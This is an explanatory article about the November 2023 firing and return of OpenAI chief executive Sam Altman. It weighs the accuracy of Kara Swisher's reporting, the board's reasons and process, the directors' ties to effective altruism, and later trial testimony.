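# Kara Swisher's dispute with the OpenAI board over the firing of Sam Altman

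## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and who was involved?

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving. Kara Swisher, a veteran technology journalist, posted news of the crisis on social media as it unfolded. She called the directors clumsy and inexperienced, and passed on the view that they were effective altruists. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement, part of which gives priority to preventing catastrophe from AI. The board's defenders replied that the directors had acted on evidence of dishonesty, and that Swisher was too close to Altman.

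### A company under a nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every area, benefits all of humanity. The research turned out to need billions of dollars of computing power, so in March 2019 the nonprofit set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money.

Under the unusual terms that OpenAI (2019) published at the time, investors and employees could earn a return only up to a cap, which for the first round was 100 times the sum invested. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. They all signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if that meant losing some or all of their stake. The nonprofit's directors kept control. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake in the company, and only directors without a stake could vote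 on matters where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman had said that he owned no shares directly, according to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI after CEO Sam Altman's bombshell firing* (2023).

By autumn 2023, this nonprofit board controlled one of the world's most valuable start-ups, which a planned share sale valued at about $86 billion. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board. *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023), published during the crisis, explained that OpenAI's investors, unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, could not vote out directors. But the investors had the money OpenAI would need next, and Microsoft could also withhold the computing power it supplied for OpenAI's products.

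OpenAI's directors had "complete, unchecked power to remove the CEO", according to OPB's *How OpenAI’s origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (2023). Most large technology companies give their boards less power. At Meta and Google, for example, special voting shares keep the founders in control, so a board could hardly remove them against their will (Newsday, 2023). OpenAI has since reorganised. Its for-profit arm is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its legal form. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, controls it.

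### Six directors

The board had nine directors at the end of 2021, according to *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which Loeber compiled from tax filings and archived web pages the day after the firing. Three of them left in the first seven months of 2023 and were not replaced. They were Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who cited possible conflicts with his investments; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman who was running for president.

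Three of the remaining six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, an early Facebook employee who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting. A majority of the six directors was four, so the three independents needed one insider, and Sutskever voted with them. On a board of nine, they would have needed five votes. Loeber thinks the firing would have been less likely had even one of the three departed directors stayed. One more vote for Altman would not have blocked the removal, since four is still a majority of seven. Blocking it would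 have taken two more, though a single extra director might have persuaded the others not to fire him.

### Toner, McCauley and effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Its members favour problems that other donors neglect, and some came to see advanced AI as one of them. The journalist Casey Newton recounted in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written three days after the firing, that EA groups were funding research into AI's long-term consequences well before chatbots were widely available. These groups feared that progress in AI would speed up and compound until it produced a superintelligence before anyone had prepared for one.

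In November 2023 the name "effective altruist" carried a stigma. One of the movement's most famous adherents was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had set out to get rich as fast as possible to give the money away. FTX collapsed in late 2022, and it emerged that he had defrauded its customers of billions of dollars. Many effective altruists had nothing to do with FTX, but the public had first heard of the movement through Bankman-Fried.

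Newton wrote that two of the six directors, Toner and McCauley, had worked in the movement. Both had verifiable ties to it, though of different kinds.

Toner's ties to effective altruism are mostly through employers and funders. She was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, where she advised policymakers and grant-makers on AI policy, according to *Helen Toner*, her official biography at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the charity researcher Holden Karnofsky helped to set up, has been a major funder of causes that effective altruists favour. Toner then lived in Beijing, studying Chinese AI as a research affiliate of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In 2019 she joined CSET, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had launched with a grant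 of $55 million over five years. She was its director of strategy and foundational research grants at the time of the firing, and is now its executive director.

Toner's seat at OpenAI has a similar history. According to Loeber, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in March 2017 and Karnofsky joined the board. He stepped down in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, a rival AI company, and he invited Toner to replace him. Loeber calls the seat "bought-and-paid-for". A reader commented on the post that the agreement behind Karnofsky's seat had covered only three years and had long since expired, so he could propose Toner but could not force the board to accept her.

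McCauley's closest tie to effective altruism (EA) was her position as a trustee of Effective Ventures UK, which she had held since 2021 and still held during the firing. In February 2024 the charity announced, in *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*, that she would step down within weeks. According to the announcement, she had wanted to leave about a year earlier but stayed to help the organisation through the aftermath of FTX's collapse. LittleSis, a user-edited database, lists Effective Ventures as the parent of two of the movement's central institutions: the Centre for Effective Altruism, which builds and supports the EA community, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Outside the movement, McCauley was an adjunct senior management scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. She had sat on OpenAI's board since 2018, well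 before Toner joined.

The two women also sat together on GovAI's advisory board, which by Loeber's count had six members. Loeber says most of GovAI's money came from Open Philanthropy, and objects to two of OpenAI's six directors being so closely associated with an organisation described in the post as "highly ideological". Another reader disputed that label.

Newton did not connect D'Angelo or Sutskever with the movement. Loeber objects to D'Angelo on commercial grounds, because D'Angelo was building Poe, a chatbot platform that partly used OpenAI's products and partly competed with them.

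### The five days

The directors voted on Thursday 16 November, according to a later account, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Altman spent part of that day on stage at an Asia-Pacific business summit in San Francisco. At about noon on Friday, the board told him on a video call that he was fired. Within half an hour, Sutskever had called Brockman, the board's chair, to say that Altman had been fired and that Brockman was being removed as chair. Brockman had not known that the other directors were meeting. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly heard one minute before the public did.

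OpenAI (2023) announced on its website that the board had removed Altman because it had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. The board said it no longer had confidence in him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board expected Brockman to stay on as president and report to her, but he resigned within hours, writing in a note to staff, "Based on today’s news, I quit" (Fortune, 2023). Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, left as well.

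By Saturday the directors were discussing whether to take Altman back. Microsoft, much of OpenAI's management, and Thrive Capital, the investment firm leading the share sale, wanted him reinstated. The Verge reported that the board had agreed in principle to resign and let him return, but had then missed the deadline for doing so. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit.

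On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Altman's side wanted new directors and a statement clearing him of wrongdoing. Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman, was trying to rehire both men while the directors looked for another chief executive. Two technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, reportedly turned down the job, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, declined to discuss a possible merger of the two companies. That night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. A few hours later Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.

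On Monday, OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Early reports counted just over 700 signatures, and eventually 745 of about 770 employees signed, or roughly 97 per cent. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs and already held an exclusive licence to much of OpenAI's technology. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the firing four days earlier. "I never intended to harm OpenAI", he wrote on X, adding that he would do everything he could to reunite the company. After he changed sides, only the three independent directors on the board still supported the decision.

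They settled late on Tuesday. Early on Wednesday 22 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board of three. Fortune reported the agreement within hours. The new chair was Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the other members were Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director who stayed from the old board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Shear, who had been chief executive for about two days, wrote that he was "deeply pleased".

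Altman made concessions too. Neither he nor Brockman got his board seat back at first, and he accepted an investigation into what had happened. OpenAI confirmed his return on 29 November and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board. On 8 December Taylor announced that he and Summers had picked two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale to carry out the investigation. It ended in March 2024, and Altman then rejoined the board.

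### Kara Swisher

By November 2023, Swisher had covered the technology industry for about three decades. She had reported for The Wall Street Journal and other major newspapers, and had founded the All Things Digital conference and the technology news site Recode. She was known for her access to the industry's leaders and for hard questioning. *'Podcasts are the NBA'* (Sloan, 2026) describes how she persuaded the rivals Steve Jobs and Bill Gates to appear on stage together, and how Mark Zuckerberg broke into a sweat under her questions. By 2023, most of her work was in podcasts. She hosted the interview show On with Kara Swisher, and since 2018 had co-hosted Pivot, a technology and business podcast, with the entrepreneur Scott Galloway.

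She no longer had a daily outlet for news. In a March 2024 conversation in San Francisco, transcribed in City Arts & Lectures' *Kara Swisher in the hot seat!* (2024), she explained that she had retired from beat reporting years earlier, that Recode was gone and that she wasn't writing every day. When people began calling her about OpenAI that weekend, she posted what she learned on X and Threads, one item at a time.

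## What did Swisher report, and how accurate was it?

Most of what Swisher posted about people's actions was right. Her main mistake was predicting that Microsoft would get voting seats on OpenAI's board. She also missed that Mira Murati, who spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back, had earlier helped the directors build their case against him.

### The first night

On Friday 17 November, the day of the firing, Swisher wrote that "more major departures" were imminent at OpenAI, and Fortune quoted the forecast the same day. Brockman and three senior researchers then resigned. The forecast suggests that someone who knew their plans was talking to her. She was also right that Microsoft had learned of the firing only minutes before the public.

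Her biggest scoop that night concerned Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Sources told her that he was "at the center of this", that his tensions with Altman and Brockman over "role and influence" had grown, and that "he got the board on his side". The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why OpenAI Fired Sam Altman* credited her with being first to publish the reason for the firing. In the same posts, she attributed the firing to a "misalignment" between the company's profit-seeking and nonprofit sides. The Week's *Inside Sam Altman's 'extraordinary firing' from OpenAI* soon called this the most popular theory, but it is more contested than the facts she reported.

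Sworn evidence has since confirmed that Sutskever was central. Much of it comes from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he co-founded, of betraying its nonprofit mission. Toner testified by video that one starting point for the firing was Sutskever confiding his concerns about Altman (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever said he had been thinking about those concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He had also sent the independent directors a long memo on Altman's conduct.

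An email from that weekend closely matches Swisher's version. On Sunday morning, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told colleagues that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss", according to Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026). The email is weaker confirmation than the testimony because Microsoft was backing Altman and Scott may have been hearing from the same people as Swisher.

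Her phrase about Sutskever getting the board on his side is less accurate. It suggests that the independent directors were only taking up his complaints, when they had their own. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and in some cases lied to it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus transcribed the passage in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*.

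### Altman and Toner

Swisher also reported tension between Altman and Toner, and said Toner might have been pressed to leave the board. Other reporters soon traced the tension to *Decoding Intentions*, a policy paper Toner had co-written in October 2023. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" on safety that the chatbot may have set off. It also praised OpenAI's rival Anthropic for at first holding back its own chatbot, Claude. The New York Times saw an email about a meeting at which Altman raised the paper with Toner, according to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*.

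The tension and the pressure were both real. Charles Duhigg of The New Yorker, citing a source familiar with the events, reported that Altman had set directors against one another to force Toner out. Toner later said on the record that Altman had lied to other directors to get her removed.

Swisher reported the quarrel between Toner and Altman but not Altman's alleged lying, which changes the meaning of the story. Without that allegation, Toner seems to have had a personal motive for voting against Altman. If Toner's account is right, the attempt to remove her was itself an example of what the board meant by "not consistently candid".

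### The Nadella interview

On Monday 20 November, Swisher interviewed Nadella for her podcast. The edited text of On With Kara Swisher (2023) is probably her most useful reporting from the crisis, because it put the head of OpenAI's biggest backer on the record.

Nadella said that nobody had consulted him, and that "at the very least" somebody should have. Microsoft had dealt with Altman and his managers and had no relationship with the nonprofit board. The only director Nadella knew was Adam D'Angelo. When Swisher asked whether the board's allegations had worried him, he said he had not heard any, including in his conversations with the directors. He testified similarly in 2026, saying he never got a specific explanation beyond the board's public statement, according to GeekWire.

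He also said that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft would still have the rights to the technology, as well as the people, computing power and data to carry on alone. Swisher suggested that he might get OpenAI "for free" if all its employees moved to Microsoft. He denied that this was the aim and said that Microsoft had been happy with things as they were on Friday morning.

Swisher got less from Nadella about his own part in the negotiations. She said she understood that he had been involved in the effort to bring Altman back. He replied that he "didn't engage with the OpenAI board" over the weekend and had simply told everyone that Microsoft would support whatever they chose. Yet he had been the mediator on Sunday, and Holmes and Clark, in *Microsoft Eyes Seat on OpenAI’s Revamped Board*, reported that he was personally helping Murati in the talks over Altman's return. Swisher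 moved on to the size of Microsoft's investment.

Swisher stated her opinions openly. She called the board's conduct "nontransparent", said the directors had in effect called Altman a liar, and told Nadella she didn't think they would stay.

### Seats for Microsoft

The next day, a few hours before the two sides settled, Swisher (2023) posted that "fruitful negotiations" were under way. D'Angelo and Emmett Shear, the new interim chief executive, were speaking for the board. She said Altman's side included two well-known friends from the industry, Brian Chesky of Airbnb and Bret Taylor. She predicted that Altman would return as chief executive, that perhaps one of the current directors would stay, and that the new board would be larger.

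She was right about Altman, and D'Angelo did stay. The new board was smaller at first, though it has since grown to eight.

Her forecast about Microsoft was less accurate. She wrote that the company was "likely to get board seats", "maybe two", and cited her interview with Nadella the day before, in which he said that Microsoft would never again let itself be surprised like this. But when she asked him whether that meant a seat or an observer, he put off the question. Jones (2023) wrote in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*, on the evening of the interview, that Nadella had left it unclear whether Microsoft would push for a director of its own. Holmes and Clark, reporting for The Information, correctly identified the possible outcomes as a seat or a non-voting observer.

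Microsoft got only an observer, who may attend meetings and see confidential information but has no say in electing directors (Reuters, *Microsoft to take non-voting, observer position on OpenAI's board*, 2023).

Swisher was more accurate about Microsoft's influence than about its board seats, though she reported only part of that influence. She wrote that Microsoft's people were "being kept up to speed". In a text thread from the same day, which became evidence at the Musk trial, Nadella and two of his executives discussed possible directors with Altman. According to GeekWire, Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. When Altman proposed Taylor, Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, he asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with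 it". Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board was free to ignore his suggestions. He has also said that Microsoft did not want a seat.

### What she missed

Swisher correctly told Nadella that Murati was already working to bring Altman and Brockman back when she took over as interim chief executive. In texts published at the trial, Murati told Altman that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this", and described Shear, who was about to replace her, as "rando twitch guy", according to The Verge Today (2026).

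But Murati had also given the directors some of their most detailed evidence of Altman's failings as a manager. They felt unable to disclose this, and had counted on her to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent chief executive. In testimony reported by Bloomberg Government, she said Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth.

Swisher's posts gave readers no reason to suspect any of this. Murati's name came first on the employees' letter, and her support for Altman looked like that of a colleague who had no complaints about him. The directors' silence explains much of the omission, so it would be unfair to blame Swisher alone for it.

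Swisher had less excuse for neglecting the complaints about how Altman treated people. The day after his return, The Washington Post reported that the board had been concerned that he had a pattern of manipulating people and setting them against one another, and that he had tried to remove checks on his power. Swisher had heard similar claims. According to Disconnect's *Kara Swisher's story about Sam Altman is falling apart*, when she heard that Altman was "manipulative and headstrong", she remarked that this sounded like a typical Silicon Valley chief executive.

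### How she worked

On 7 March 2024, Altman interviewed Swisher on stage in San Francisco as part of the tour for her memoir, *Burn Book*. Her Vox Media podcast later released the conversation as *How did Kara Scoop OpenAI, and More on Burn Book*. Altman said that she had known a lot about the crisis and that he would like to know how.

Swisher said she started posting partly because she was irritated that people who should have known better were repeating rumours about the reason for the firing. Some of the rumours were about Altman's private life, and she thought many of those were anti-gay. She said she checked the rumours, found them false and began correcting them in public. She called each item she posted a "scooplet", and admitted it was also "a little bit fun" to find she could still do it.

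Swisher would not name her sources, saying only that they were "everybody". Altman apparently wasn't one of them. She said he promised to call back soon and then didn't, but he thought he had called once matters had settled. When he said that some people honour their confidentiality obligations and some don't, she replied that most don't, which was good for her business.

At least some of the people Swisher heard from opposed Altman. One of her first posts quoted a person on his side who called the firing a "coup" and another who thought it was the right move. On stage, she recalled being told that humanity was doomed unless she helped stop him. Altman asked which board member had said so. She refused to tell him, and it is unclear from the City Arts & Lectures transcript whether any board member had.

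She said she also guessed. She knew the personalities involved, worked out what each was probably up to, and then made calls to check. This is a good way to predict who will resign or which side will win, but it is unlikely to reveal what is in a confidential memo. It may also have inclined her to see the whole affair as a clash of personalities, which she told the audience was "just a power struggle".

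### Was she too close to Altman?

In Disconnect in May 2024, the technology critic Paris Marx argued that Swisher's posts gave the version of events that Altman wanted told, in which rivals on the board had betrayed him without a legitimate reason, and that she was "a central conduit" for his campaign to return. Marx cited the remark about typical chief executives and a CNN appearance in which Swisher called for the directors to resign. Marx thought her motive was access, and that she goes easy on powerful people who still talk to her.

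After Toner's podcast interview, Marcus wrote, citing Marx, that Swisher was friendly enough with Altman that he interviewed her on her book tour, and that she should have disclosed the friendship and recused herself. Marcus also says that she blocked him on X for defending the board. He is himself a party to the dispute. He testified beside Altman in the Senate in 2023, and accuses him of misleading the senators about his financial interest in OpenAI.

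The complaint about disclosure is the weaker of the two. On the first night of the crisis Swisher said on air that she liked Altman, and in *Burn Book* she wrote that she had come to "know and like" him since they met in 2005. Someone who read only her posts could have missed the remark, but she wasn't concealing the relationship. The book-tour event took place nearly four months after the firing, so it is evidence that they were friendly but not that she already owed him a favour when he was fired. She was warm to him there, saying "You won. Be generous with your win", but she also pressed him on reports that he was raising $7 trillion and said he would have to pay copyright holders.

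Whether Swisher should have recused herself is harder to judge. She had known many of the people involved for years, including Nadella, and her scoops depended on those relationships. A rule against covering anyone she liked would have deprived readers of accurate news when the board was explaining almost nothing. It matters more that she called for the directors to go while she was also a leading source of news about them, and before anyone outside knew what evidence they had. Altman didn't call her back, but that is only a partial defence because plenty of his allies were free to talk.

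Marcus wrote that, to his knowledge, Swisher had not commented publicly on Toner's account. The closest she had come to answering it was two months earlier, on stage with Altman, when she said that journalists have a point of view and shouldn't hide it, and quoted the broadcaster Christiane Amanpour's motto, "Be truthful, not neutral". That answers the objection that she took a side, but not Marx's objection that she dismissed complaints about Altman's conduct which other reporters thought worth investigating.

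## Was the board as incompetent as Swisher said?

Swisher was largely right about how the directors carried out the firing. They didn't hear Altman's side, left much of their evidence unchecked and misjudged how employees would react. One of the four directors who voted to fire him has since testified that the process was rushed. Swisher's suggestion that they had no legitimate reason to fire him is less well supported.

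### The emergency episode

On the day of the firing, Swisher and her Pivot co-host Scott Galloway recorded New York Magazine's *Emergency Episode! Sam Altman Out at OpenAI and X's Advertiser Exodus*. She called the board's statement "cloddish". It accused Altman of lying without saying what about, so rumours spread. The directors had announced no outside investigation, and they had taken Microsoft by surprise. She blamed all this on "a very inexperienced board".

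Her later remarks were harsher. Disconnect recounts that she called the directors "incompetent" on CNN, and Marcus quotes a post in which she wrote, "A clod of a board stays consistent to its cloddery". In March 2024, on stage with Altman, she also blamed the board's make-up, saying it had become too small and unbalanced.

Galloway disagreed with her in the emergency episode. He argued that boards don't lightly fire someone who has created so much value, so the directors probably had a real reason even if they hadn't given it. He called the firing a win for corporate governance.

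His inference is sensible at an ordinary company, where directors answer to shareholders. It is weaker at OpenAI, whose directors owed their duty to the mission and had less reason to be deterred by a fall in the company's value. Still, his guess that there was a reason has held up much better than his verdict on governance, since the board had to take Altman back within days.

### The grounds

McCauley gave the directors' reasons in a video deposition that the jury saw at the Musk trial. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she described "buckets of concerns": Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from the company's senior leaders. OpenAI's structure worked only if management kept the board informed, and the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them.

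David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the same jury that a nonprofit's directors may properly dismiss a chief executive if they decide he isn't advancing the mission. He said that directors oversee the people who run the organisation, and that choosing and assessing the chief executive is one of their most important jobs. He also said that a failure to give the board complete and reliable information was unacceptable.

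Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and their questions assumed that Musk's version of the facts was true. The jury's verdict for OpenAI, covered in KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, didn't settle whether it was, because the jurors found that Musk had sued too late. But the general standard is hardly controversial, and it doesn't require proof of a crime or of any single outrageous act. If the directors had good reason to distrust Altman, they had grounds to fire him. Even the WilmerHale review's finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" doesn't mean that a board couldn't choose to remove him.

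### Weeks of talk, few checks

The directors didn't act on impulse. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for them, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He was more guarded in an earlier deposition, from October 2025, which a user of the forum LessWrong posted as *ilya sutskever deposition transcript*. He said then that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because removing him hadn't seemed feasible.

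Toner said in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024) that the board had first tried to improve its oversight with better structures and processes. Then, she said, mostly in October 2023, two executives began describing their experiences with Altman and backed them with screenshots and documents. By her account, the directors discussed this intensively for several weeks. They voted on a 15-minute video call, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*.

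The directors spent much less effort testing what they had heard. In deposition testimony covered in The Verge's live blog of the trial (Field and Lopatto, 2026), Toner said the board had not let Altman or Brockman give their side and had not pulled either man's personnel file. It also had not asked Microsoft, other investors or customers for input.

Sutskever's deposition is more damaging. His 52-page memo on Altman relied on screenshots, most or all of which came from Murati. When she had told him about other people's dealings with Altman, he generally hadn't asked those people. Asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

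The memo suggested that the directors talk to certain employees, but Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about doing so. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". None of this makes the memo's claims false, and the independent directors also had their own experience of Altman to go on. But the memo was weak support for specific accusations that Altman's allies were bound to contest.

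Earlier in the same deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked him about the process that led to the firing. He answered that it "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". Swisher had said nearly the same thing on the first day. He repeated these criticisms at the trial and added that his colleagues had accepted "legal advice that wasn’t very good", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

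Sutskever isn't a neutral witness. He had changed sides within days of the vote, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Yet he didn't disown the decision, and told the court he had supported firing Altman because no organisation can reach a grand goal if its executives don't have correct information. He also shared responsibility for the haste he criticised, since he had written the memo and cast the fourth vote.

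"Inexperienced" also needs some qualification. McCauley had been a director for five years, and D'Angelo ran his own company. They knew OpenAI's board well enough but probably had little practice at removing a famous chief executive against the wishes of his staff and investors, which few directors attempt.

The lack of an outside investigation therefore mattered, because independent lawyers could have interviewed Kwon and the others and put the accusations to Altman. The directors had reason to fear that he would hear of any inquiry and act first, but they could have suspended him while it ran, or announced one when they fired him. Instead, the outside inquiry began only after he was back in charge.

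### What the directors did not foresee

Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about the firing, but nearly all of them threatened to quit. Altman said he had warned the directors on the Friday call that announcing the firing in a blog post would cause chaos. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), he recalled telling them, "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it," and the board replied that it was too late to stop.

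That weekend the directors had a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever didn't know which side had approached the other first. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive director. Toner testified that the merger was worth considering "among our set of difficult options". The board probably had no firm plan for the succession if it was discussing a takeover by a rival within two days of firing Altman.

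Swisher's later point about the board's size also has some support. The directors had been feuding over whom to appoint to the empty seats, according to a news report that Willison (2023) discussed on his blog. Altman was one of those directors, so the independent directors weren't solely to blame for the vacancies. Sutskever had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures gave him one, and by his account the board Swisher thought unbalanced was the first on which a vote to remove Altman could succeed.

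### Why they kept it secret

Toner defended the secrecy and speed by saying that as soon as Altman had any inkling of the plan, he would do everything in his power to undermine the board and stop it from reaching a vote. So the directors told almost no one in advance except their legal team.

Sutskever had the same fear. He sent his memo only to the independent directors, and used a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". According to the news report that Willison discussed, a senior scientist and other researchers had already gone to the board in 2021 to try to push Altman out. They failed, and left to found Anthropic.

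Marx argues in Disconnect that events proved Toner right, because Altman did fight the board as hard as he could. This is only partly convincing. Almost any founder would fight after colleagues fired him without a hearing, so his reaction doesn't show what he would have done if they had given him one. He also didn't fight at first. According to the Star-Advertiser, he asked "How can I help?" on the call and promised to support an interim chief executive, then changed his mind within hours. Still, the directors needed all four votes, including that of Sutskever, who soon changed sides under pressure. With a week's warning, Altman might well have won him over before the vote.

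The same reasoning applies to the board's failure to consult Microsoft, which might have alerted Altman. Nadella disagreed. He testified that a director should have contacted him first, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and strategic partner, and he called the episode "amateur city", Courthouse News reported. He had a great deal of money at stake, and the nonprofit board did not owe him a say. He had a better case when he complained that the directors still gave him no details afterwards. The phrase "not consistently candid", he said, "just didn't sort of suffice", according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. By then Altman knew he had been fired, so the board no longer needed to surprise him.

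### Why they stayed silent

The directors' defenders have several explanations for the silence that followed, but not all of them fit the dates. In December 2023, Fortune reported Toner's claim that a company lawyer had used an "intimidation tactic" on her. She said the lawyer told her that the firing might cause OpenAI to collapse, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties, a director's legal obligations to the organisation, unless she resigned immediately. She said this happened during the backlash, when nearly all the staff were threatening to leave. The lawyer's warning may have made her more cautious afterwards, but it can't explain the wording of Friday's statement.

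The host of The TED AI Show said that Toner had also received advice to keep quiet during the internal investigation. That explains why she declined to give details in December, but not her silence during the five-day crisis, because Altman agreed to the investigation only as part of the settlement that ended it.

A better defence is that the evidence was hard to publish. Some of it came from people who still worked at OpenAI, and Toner says that many of them were afraid of retaliation. In Clearer Thinking's *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025), she described a collective action problem in which each person has an interest in keeping quiet as long as they expect a powerful figure to stay in power. The case against Altman was also cumulative, which would have made it hard to convey in a short press statement. She said that Altman could always offer an innocent-sounding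 explanation for any one incident, and that the directors had lost trust in him after years of such incidents.

But some of the examples Toner eventually gave did not depend on frightened witnesses. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. The directors knew both things first-hand and could have told Nadella and the executives privately, even if their lawyers objected to publishing them. Toner accepted in 2025 that people were frustrated by how little the board had shared, but she gave little explanation, calling the reason "a long, complicated, and really not that interesting story".

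Other people explained the firing instead, and Platformer collected their conflicting accounts at the time. Sutskever told staff that it had been necessary to make sure OpenAI built AI that benefits everyone, which some took to mean that the company was moving too fast. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, ruled out malfeasance and any problem with safety or finance, and called the firing a "breakdown in communication". Shear said that it was not over any specific disagreement about safety, but did not give the reason. Newton thought that these statements nearly exonerated Altman, and that the board's silence had made him the hero of the story.

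Toner's own complaint supports Swisher here. She said that within hours the public had settled on a story of safety versus progress, which she called "not at all connected to reality". Swisher had warned on the first day that a vague accusation would lead to rumours.

When the directors did speak to the executives, they made things worse. The executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her claim is defensible for a nonprofit whose duty is to the public, and she defended it again that December. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be true, but he thought it was definitely untrue that weekend. Her reply was also a poor way to win over people whose jobs and shares were at risk.

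A fuller explanation might not have saved the board. Newton thought the board had "botched its role badly", but also that it could never have won a fight against such a popular leader, even if it had communicated well. Toner blames the belief inside the company that the only choices were Altman's immediate return or OpenAI's destruction, and notes that some employees were about to make a lot of money from the share sale. The directors could have foreseen most of these pressures when they voted on the Thursday.

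## Did effective altruism drive the firing?

Effective altruism was probably not the main cause. Two of the four directors who voted to fire Altman had ties to the movement, and their worry about dangerous AI may have made them less willing to overlook his conduct. But much of the evidence against him came from Sutskever and Murati, who had no known ties to the movement, and most of that evidence was about his honesty.

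### Swisher's changing explanations

Swisher first attributed the firing to a "misalignment" between OpenAI's profit-seeking and nonprofit sides. She named DevDay, a developer conference held eleven days before the firing, as the breaking point. Altman had announced custom versions of ChatGPT there, and in her account he was turning research into products faster than the cautious side of the company could accept.

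Swisher posted a text in which a source called the directors effective altruists, and added some doubt of her own. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, went much further and publicly blamed the directors' belief in effective altruism for the firing.

Later that month, she rejected the idea on CNN that the firing had pitted people who wanted to go faster against people who wanted more guardrails. According to Slashdot's *Does OpenAI's Origins Explain the Sam Altman Drama?*, she called it "a false dichotomy" because Altman talked about AI's problems more than most people in tech did.

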